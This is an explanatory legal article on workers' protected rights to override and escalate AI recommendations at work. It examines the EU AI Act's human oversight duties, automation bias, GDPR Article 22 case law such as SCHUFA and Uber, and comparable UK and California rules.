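# Protected rights to override and escalate AI recommendations at work, and human oversight under the EU AI Act

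## The people who review AI recommendations and the rules that concern them

Many employers use software to rank job applicants, plan shifts or score performance, and ask a person to check the result before it takes effect. For systems in sensitive uses, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that someone have the ability and authority to override the output. A protected override right adds a ban, in law or in a contract, on punishing that person for using this authority. The Act's articles on human oversight, its term for arrangements that let people monitor, override and stop such a system, contain no such ban.

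### A recruiter and a ranked shortlist

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a transport planner and receives 300 applications. Its recruitment software scores each CV against the job description and records of earlier hires, and labels the top five applicants "high fit". A recruiter has to approve the shortlist by the end of the day. One applicant far down the list, labelled "low fit", ran a competitor's dispatch desk for six years. The low score might be explained by a two-year gap in the CV, an unusual job title, or something the recruiter has overlooked.

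Questioning the rejection means looking into it before deciding anything, by reading the whole CV, finding out what went into the score, and perhaps asking the hiring manager whether the gap matters. Overriding means deciding to reject, change or reverse the recommendation, here by adding the applicant to the shortlist. Removing one of the top five would also be an override. Escalating means passing the doubt to someone with more authority or expertise, who must answer.

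The difference between overriding and escalating matters when a problem affects more than one CV. Say the recruiter looks further and finds four more applicants with low scores and good experience, all women whose CVs show a gap for parental leave. Five overrides would correct this shortlist, but the software would still have the same fault when the next vacancy opens. The recruiter probably cannot change the software or switch it off, so they have reason to escalate the problem as well.

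The recruiter is a reviewer, meaning a worker or manager who checks an AI system's recommendation before or after it takes effect. A recommendation can be a score, a ranking, an alert or a proposed decision. The applicant is the affected person. In other settings, the affected person would be a worker, a patient or a citizen who has applied for a benefit.

Apart from the details of the CVs, this case is mostly typical. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance, part of its online help desk for the AI Act, describes almost the same tool, which sorts candidates into a "top 5" or into high and low fit, while recruiters can override it at their discretion. The guidance also describes caseworkers in employment agencies, who are reviewers too. They receive ranked matches between jobseekers and vacancies and may rely heavily on them because of the volume of applications.

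### The reviewer's right and the applicant's right

The reviewer's right to override an AI recommendation is separate from the affected person's right to have a decision reviewed. Both rights put a human between a machine's output and its consequences, and people often confuse them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, contains a clear version of the affected person's right. It covers work that people get through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing. A courier whose account the platform suspends can demand an explanation and talk to a contact person who knows the facts. The courier can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply to the courier in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, compensate the courier.

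The recruiter initiates an override, possibly before there is any decision to complain about, and the applicant may never learn of it. To override a recommendation, the recruiter needs access to the CV, time, permission, and some assurance that using that permission will not count against them at their next appraisal. A right for applicants to complain does not provide any of these.

The two rights meet when an affected person asks for a review, because the reviewer is usually an employee of the organisation that made the decision. If this employee fears the consequences of finding against the system, the affected person's right loses much of its value. The European Union's directive protects the two groups in separate articles, one for platform workers who complain and another for the people who oversee the systems. Public accounts tend to focus on the first group. The Brussels Times' *EU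 pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, for instance, mentions access to human review and the ability to contest decisions but not the protection for reviewers.

### Which law covers what

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. Under the definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. A logistics company that built its own ranking tool and used it under its own name would be both. The recruiter is neither, so the Act affects the recruiter indirectly. It requires the provider to design the system so that a person can override it, and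 the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Those requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. High risk is the second highest of the Act's four risk levels, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those used for recruitment and selection and those that affect the terms of a working relationship. Among the Commission's examples of the latter are a program that allocates cases to lawyers by how fast they answer email and a scheduler that gives the best shifts to the workers with the best ratings. Tools that only book interview slots or file CVs in a searchable database are exempt from the high-risk rules because their tasks are narrow and procedural.

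Having a recruiter review a ranking tool's results does not remove the tool from the high-risk class. In the Commission's example, recruiters keep full discretion, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft classification guidelines likewise treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

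Two other EU laws can apply alongside the AI Act, each with a different trigger. The AI Act applies because of the type of system, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because an organisation processes personal data, and the Platform Work Directive because of the form of work. The first two therefore cover the logistics company's recruiter, but the directive does not. A delivery platform that uses AI to suspend couriers can fall under all three. Only the directive combines authority to override automated decisions with protection from dismissal and other adverse treatment for using it, and it does so only on platforms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), describes a gap in these laws. A scheduling program that follows fixed rules may not meet the AI Act's definition of AI, and if a supermarket uses it, the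 directive does not apply either. That leaves the GDPR, which has safeguards for personal data and for certain automated decisions, but a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The paper argues for a new EU law to fill this gap.

### When the duties start

The logistics company does not yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and worker management. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so some reviewers in hospitals will wait longer than the recruiter. The main reasons the amendment's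 preamble gives for the delay are that the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were late. The Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

An exception for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception applies by type and model, so once the provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same unchanged product, and later buyers are covered too. A private employer could run a ranking tool from 2026 well into the 2030s without taking on the high-risk duties, provided its design doesn't change significantly. It is hard to guess how often this will happen, because suppliers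 update recruitment software constantly and some of those updates will presumably count as significant. For systems intended for use by public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Some of the Act already applies. The ban on emotion recognition at work has been in force since February 2025, with limited exceptions. A rule more relevant to reviewers requires employers that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use such systems sensibly. The European Union weakened this duty in the same amendment. Under the current text, employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

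Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a tally by EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as meeting it. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law.

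### How common algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management is the use of automated systems to allocate, monitor, evaluate or discipline work. In the most recent figures, from a Flash Eurobarometer (a quick opinion survey for the European Commission) published in October 2026, 42% of the small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps (the next size up) surveyed said they already used AI or algorithmic management. Another 21% planned to. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), the category includes systems with and without AI, and both tools that decide and tools that only recommend. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental.

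News reports differ on what the more detailed percentages measure. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives them as shares of the companies that use such tools: 47% for customer service, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. dpa-AFX presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, which can hardly be right, because the 47% for customer service would then exceed the 42% that use the tools at all. On the Brussels Times' reading, about 15% of all surveyed companies use the tools to monitor performance (36% of 42%), and about 13% use them for planning and scheduling. These figures, which concern the management of staff, are much lower than the headline figure.

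The same survey suggests that nearly all of these companies have somebody in the reviewer's position. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, a Romanian report on the results, puts the share who say that people take the decisions at 90%, against 2% with fully automated systems. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often people depart from what the software proposes. A manager could truthfully report human involvement even at the ride-hailing platform in one of the European Commission's examples, where human oversight exists formally but the algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything.

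The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports answers from more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, surveyed in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Of these workers, 24% had their schedules set automatically, and 37% said that their employer used AI or other tools to monitor working hours. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 42% because they count workers, including those in the large companies that the Eurobarometer left out. The share of EU businesses that use AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. That share is not directly comparable with the 42% either, because it leaves out management software without AI, which the Eurobarometer included.

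### Authority without protection

Under the AI Act, the logistics company will in time have to give the recruiter, or someone else, the authority to put the low-scoring applicant on the shortlist. The recruiter might still choose not to use it, because an override takes time on a day with a deadline, and if the new planner turns out badly, the decision can be traced to the recruiter. If the recruiter approves the software's list and a good applicant never hears back, probably nobody will notice. The career risk of overriding is the chance that it harms the reviewer's job, pay or prospects, through anything from a poor appraisal to dismissal.

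Reviewers may stay silent because of automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong, as well as career risk. A ban on punishment can help only reviewers who have seen a problem and are holding back, so it does nothing for a recruiter who never doubts the score. Experiments can partly show how many reviewers are in that position, and their legal protection depends on the AI Act and several other statutes. Both bear on whether authority to override is enough when nothing protects the person who uses it.

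## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight at work

Two articles of the AI Act matter most to reviewers. Article 14 sets requirements for how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 sets requirements for how the deployer uses it, including whom the deployer puts in charge of oversight. The amendment of July 2026 postponed both articles without changing their wording.

### What the provider builds in and what it leaves to the employer

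Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the current text). The software company in the recruitment example could not sell a tool that rejects applicants by itself and gives the recruiter no screen for seeing or preventing the rejections.

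Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight is particularly meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The purpose of oversight is narrower than ensuring good hiring. Low scores for women who took parental leave clearly fall within it, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. A low score caused by an unusual job title is a poor recommendation but probably not a risk of this kind. The recruiter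 must still be able to override that score, because the override provision in Article 14(4) applies in any particular situation.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows the full CV beside the score. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily limit on applications per recruiter or a second look at a sample of rejections. The Act does not list specific measures, so these examples are only illustrations.

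The provider's instructions for use have legal weight because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow them. A provider could in principle use the instructions to forbid employers from counting overrides against reviewers. Article 14 does not require this, and a software company has little reason to interfere in how its customers appraise their staff.

These rules may differ for reviewers in hospitals. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, allows the European Commission to limit how far Article 14 and some other articles apply to AI in certain regulated products, if the EU's product rules already protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals would keep their duties as deployers.

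### Staying aware of automation bias

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". Under points (a) and (c), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret the output correctly. A recruiter, for instance, would need to know that the scores depend on records of earlier hires and that a score of 62 does not mean a 62% chance of doing the job well.

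Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Two legal scholars, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), believe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, although reviewers are prone to others, such as distrusting algorithms too much. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation in the legislative history for singling it out.

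Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. The causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, interface design, and how accountable reviewers are for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the employer controls much of the rest. In the recruitment example, the software company can put a warning above the ranking, but the logistics company wants 300 applications dealt with by the end of the day.

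Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to display a notice. They argue that a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider has to check whether its measures actually make people aware. They also worry that a provider that fears a fine might design its system to cast doubt on its own output. Reviewers might then reject too many good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the affected persons.

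A breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval shows very little because bias usually becomes visible only over many decisions. The scholars expect that courts would have to rely on testimony from experts who had studied records such as the time stamps on decisions. A log showing that a recruiter approved every shortlist within ten seconds would be some evidence of bias.

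The experts would also need some idea of what the right decision was, and often there is no agreed answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider of a hiring tool treats its results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. But one more interview for a woman would make the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the matter. If the recruiter approves the list, the log will look the same whether they thought about this or simply trusted the software.

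### Overriding an output and stopping the system

Point (d) is the closest the Act comes to a right to override. Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a recruiter who reads the CVs without opening the ranking is not using the system, and one who looks at the ranking but sets it aside is disregarding it. Putting a low-scoring applicant on the shortlist overrides the output, and withdrawing a rejection after it has gone out reverses it. Reversal is probably the hardest to build, because the applicant may have read the email and taken another job. A sensible provider might have the tool hold rejections for a day or two.

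These requirements concern what the system makes possible. If the tool has a working override function, the provider has largely satisfied point (d), even if the company that bought the tool tells its recruiters never to use the override. Any objection to that instruction has to be based on Article 26.

Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is harder to picture for a ranking tool than for a robot arm, because stopping the tool after it has scored 150 of 300 applications could leave the other 150 unread. A safe halt would presumably mean holding back any pending rejections and passing the unscored applications to the recruiters.

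The recruiter in the example probably has no such button. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" seems to let a company divide the five abilities among several people, so that recruiters can override individual scores and an IT manager can stop the tool. If so, a recruiter who finds a fault in the software has to escalate it. Article 26(5) requires the company, as the deployer, to suspend a system that presents a risk, but it does not assign that duty to any named employee.

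### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Because matching the wrong person can have serious consequences, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

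Few recruiters will use such a system, but the two-person rule is a useful comparison because it changes what happens when a reviewer has doubts. A security guard who is unsure about a match only has to withhold confirmation, and nothing happens to the person on the camera, whereas a recruiter who is unsure about a ranking usually has to intervene and explain why, or the ranking takes effect. The rule also spreads responsibility, and the Act has no similar rule for hiring, pay or dismissal.

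### What the employer must provide

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the "necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define these words or set minimum hours of training, a maximum caseload or a level of seniority. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should help to determine what is necessary, and that employers should therefore have to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, and it would fill much of the gap they find in Article 14(4)(b).

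Under Article 26(3), this duty leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The logistics company can decide who reviews shortlists, how many people do so and how long they get for each one. The deployer's other obligations under EU and national law also still apply, so the company must still comply with existing employment law.

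The EDPS (2025), the authority that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. A recruiter with ten seconds per CV can do little to improve the shortlist, but could easily be blamed for it, which could harm their career.

Everyone else who works with AI is covered only by the weakened literacy duty in Article 4. Measures taken under that duty must take into account people's knowledge and experience, the context, and the persons on whom they will use the system. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the earlier duty to ensure literacy did not suit all companies and burdened small ones in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The change may matter less for reviewers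 of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires the person in charge of oversight to have the necessary competence and training. An employer that offered a course from which nobody learned anything might satisfy Article 4 but would struggle to comply with Article 26(2).

### Why a human final decision is not an exemption

As the ranking tool example showed, an employer or provider cannot escape these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human at the end of the process does not change. A hiring tool can be high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, for instance by prioritising certain applicants.

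Human involvement can matter indirectly. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system on any of four grounds:

- its task is narrow and procedural
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
- its task is preparatory

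How people work with the system can help show that one of these grounds applies. But according to the European Commission, the provider cannot obtain an exemption merely by requiring human involvement.

The draft is fairly strict about preparatory tasks. A tool that shows a benefits caseworker the relevant legal provisions can qualify because it gives general information, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot. None of the four grounds is available if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or likely behaviour. A tool that scores applicants for fit almost certainly does that. Because reviewers by definition receive recommendations, these exemptions should rarely affect them in the uses that Annex III covers.

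The exemption for older systems matters much more, because it frees private companies from both Article 14 and Article 26 until the system's design changes significantly. Article 111(2), as amended, ends the exemption after "significant changes" to the design, but one passage in the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's amendment makes it last only as long as the design "remains unchanged". The article is the binding part, so small updates probably do not end the exemption. The draft guidelines do not resolve this, because their passage on older systems still gives the previous cut-off date of 2 August 2026.

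### Telling workers, and watching reviewers

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. This duty does not by itself give workers a say or a veto, although the provision refers to information procedures in other EU and national law. External applicants must be informed under Article 26(11), which covers Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people.

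Neither paragraph obviously covers the recruiter, who uses the ranking tool and is not subject to it. That changes if the employer also uses software to assess the recruiter. In one example from the European Commission, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring patterns and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters conducting interviews. The draft treats this as profiling of the recruiters, so the exemption for tools that detect patterns does not apply. In another example, a tool that checks a public administration's completed decisions for quality assurance, and does not evaluate staff for purposes such as annual appraisals, could be exempt.

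Software that records how often each recruiter departs from the AI's ranking and feeds the result into appraisals would very likely be high-risk in its own right, because it evaluates workers. The employer would have to tell the recruiters about it beforehand and assign someone to oversee it. But the employer would not have to stop using the software, or explain in the notice how a high override rate affects a recruiter's rating.

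### Fines, guidance and the missing standard

Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists the maximum fine in this area as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The cap is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendment extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, so one with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. Member states set the detailed rules and can also use warnings and non-monetary measures. Authorities cannot fine an employer for neglecting Article 26 before that article applies to the system in question.

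How strictly they apply it will depend partly on guidance that does not exist yet. The draft classification guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, only help to decide whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026, but it was still outstanding in the second half of November. The Commission is also due to publish separate guidelines on the requirements and duties themselves. The 2026 amendment requires these to cover Article 26 as well, so the Commission must now explain how employers should apply the duty to provide authority and support. The amendment sets no date for that part. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they enforce their rules on penalties.

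The European standard on human oversight is also unfinished. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the Act. The original plan was to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one standard, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to that plan in its practical guide of December 2025. Oversight has since become a separate part. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. To save time, the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the result at this stage is positive. Comments then go into the next version, so an objection to the oversight standard might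 have no effect on the first edition.

The draft's table of contents, as listed by DIN, has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing a system to a safe state. It also has sections on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which go some way towards the effective measures that Laux and Ruschemeier want. Other headings cover overload and the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer. No heading concerns how an employer treats a reviewer who overrides an output, and the only one on reviewers' independence is in the chapter on biometric identification. These gaps are unsurprising because, according to DIN, the document is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, and those organisations do not usually employ the reviewers.

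### Two readings of "authority" and "support"

Articles 14 and 26 do not mention adverse treatment. Article 26(2) could still prohibit it, because it requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary authority and support, and someone whose employer punishes them for overriding the AI arguably lacks one or both. On a narrower reading, "authority" and "support" mean only the powers and resources that come with the job. The Court of Justice has not had to choose between these readings because Article 26 does not apply yet.

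The wording favours the narrow reading. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to authority "to carry out that role", which sounds like a description of powers. Article 14(5) uses the same word for the two people who check a biometric match, and there it can hardly mean more than the power to confirm the match or refuse to. The EU's lawmakers wrote an explicit protection into the Platform Work Directive in the same year, and Article 87 of the AI Act refers to the EU's whistleblower rules for people who report breaches. It would be odd if they had intended the word "authority" to provide another protection without saying so.

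The wider reading starts from the requirement that oversight be effective. A recruiter who lost a bonus for overriding a recommendation still has the power to override another, but will be more reluctant to use it. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard for Article 14 and interpret Article 26(2) accordingly. They discuss automation bias rather than punishment, but their argument extends quite naturally to punishment, because employers largely determine through appraisals what reviewers have to answer for. "Support" may be a better basis for this reading than "authority". Recital 73 and Article 14(5) list competence, training and authority, and Article 26(2) adds support, so the word presumably covers something the other three do not. But it could just as well mean time, colleagues and technical help.

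Article 26(3) is less of an obstacle to the wider reading than it first appears, because it preserves only the freedom to organise resources to implement oversight measures. A bonus scheme that penalises overrides works against those measures, so an employer would struggle to defend it under Article 26(3).

For an individual dismissal, the narrow reading seems stronger. Article 26 has no rule on who must prove why the employer acted, and it provides the reviewer with neither reinstatement nor compensation. A company-wide practice, however, could breach Article 26(2). Suppose the logistics company told its recruiters to keep overrides below 2% of recommendations and marked down anyone who exceeded the limit. A regulator could reasonably conclude that these recruiters lacked the authority that Article 26(2) requires, whatever their job descriptions said. It could then fine the company, but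 recruiters who were marked down would get nothing from the fine.

The European Commission describes the Act's protection of workers as a minimum standard, citing Article 2(11). That article allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and to encourage or permit collective agreements that do the same. A national law or an agreement with a union could therefore prohibit the 2% limit outright and give the recruiter a claim against the company.

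## When the law treats a human review as real

The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, and a company that wants to avoid those restrictions has to show that a person really took part in the decision. Over years of disputes about this, courts and data protection authorities have developed several tests of what a reviewer must know and do, and what power they must have. These tests address a question closely related to the meaning of "authority" in the AI Act.

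### Article 22 and token reviews

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the provision is a prohibition in principle, so an employer can breach it even if no applicant objects.

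There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the affected person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" could let an employer avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" at the end. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which require oversight to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output and have no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The recruiter at the logistics company who approves a shortlist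 without opening any CVs would probably fail this test, whatever their job description.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but their wording is close to Article 26(2) of the AI Act. A court that used them to interpret the Act would probably take "authority" to mean the power to change a decision, which favours the narrow reading of that article.

### When a score becomes the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

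An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In December 2023 the judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew strongly on it. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. They also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank took a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacks the information. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

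The judges treated the outcome for people with low scores as enough, and did not examine what the bank's loan officers did or whether they had permission to lend to someone with a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that whether the score counts as a decision therefore depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", and Mondaq's commentary raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the score is also ambiguous, since careful reviewers would rarely depart from a very accurate score.

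The 2% limit on overrides imagined earlier looks risky for the employer. With 300 applications, recruiters could depart from the software's recommendation only six times, so an applicant could argue that the company has given the score a determining role. The argument would be strongest if an outside service calculated the scores, as SCHUFA does, because the judges' concern about evasion related to cases with three parties. Under the guidelines, an employer that runs the ranking tool itself would still have to show that its recruiters had a real influence.

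### Uber's risk team and Ola's scores

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the people involved. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Uber had notified the drivers that they had broken its terms by committing fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that Uber told the court the deactivations were final.

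Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on a risk team in Kraków investigated it and made the decision. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that the human part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had been in personal contact with the drivers. A driver may have an innocent explanation for an odd pattern of trips, and an employee who never hears it has little to go on except the data that triggered the alert. The different rulings also show how much depends on evidence. A company that relies on human review needs to be able to show what its reviewers looked at and how they reached their conclusion.

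The Ola case, often mentioned together with the deactivations, was about access to data. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary explains that drivers wanted the information behind their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and the allocation of rides. Across the three cases, the Court of Appeal found that several practices met the test for automated decisions, including ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores. It therefore treated a score as a decision eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

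The drivers won the right to information about the logic of these decisions, and the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining them. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The employees in Kraków were not parties to the case, so their own position was not in dispute. It would be useful to know whether they could have cleared a driver flagged by the software without having to answer for it later.

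### Influence before the decision takes effect

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, describes it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). British employers now have more freedom to let software reject applicants by itself, but they must then offer safeguards, including human intervention for applicants who ask for it. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

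Whether an employer owes applicants these safeguards depends on what "meaningful" means. The ICO published draft guidance on this on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. According to Chambers's summary of the ICO's position for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. If the logistics company's software sent rejections at noon and the recruiter checked a sample the next morning, the recruiter would meet neither requirement for those applicants, even if the company later reversed some rejections.

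The ICO also asked more than 30 employers how they use automated decisions in recruitment. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) likewise mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The sample of employers was small and not necessarily representative, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about what EU companies reported about human decisions in the Eurobarometer survey.

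### California's three conditions

California has the most precise definition of the laws compared here. Its privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

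- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

An earlier draft by the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, also covered technology whose output is a key factor in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a "primary factor". The regulator narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. In California, a recruiter can now give a score more weight than anything else and the review still counts as human involvement, provided they understand the score, look at the other evidence and can decide differently. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself could count as the decision if nearly everyone with a low score was rejected.

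Under California's rule, a business that meets the three conditions avoids the duties that come with automated decisions. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, tells employers that meeting them requires trained reviewers, active review and explicit authority to alter decisions. The rule thus gives employers a financial reason to put a reviewer's authority in writing. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a ranking tool stays in the high-risk class even if a human reviews its rankings.

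### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU has not changed Article 22. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, in a package on data protection and other digital rules. That package is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026, though both are called the Digital Omnibus.

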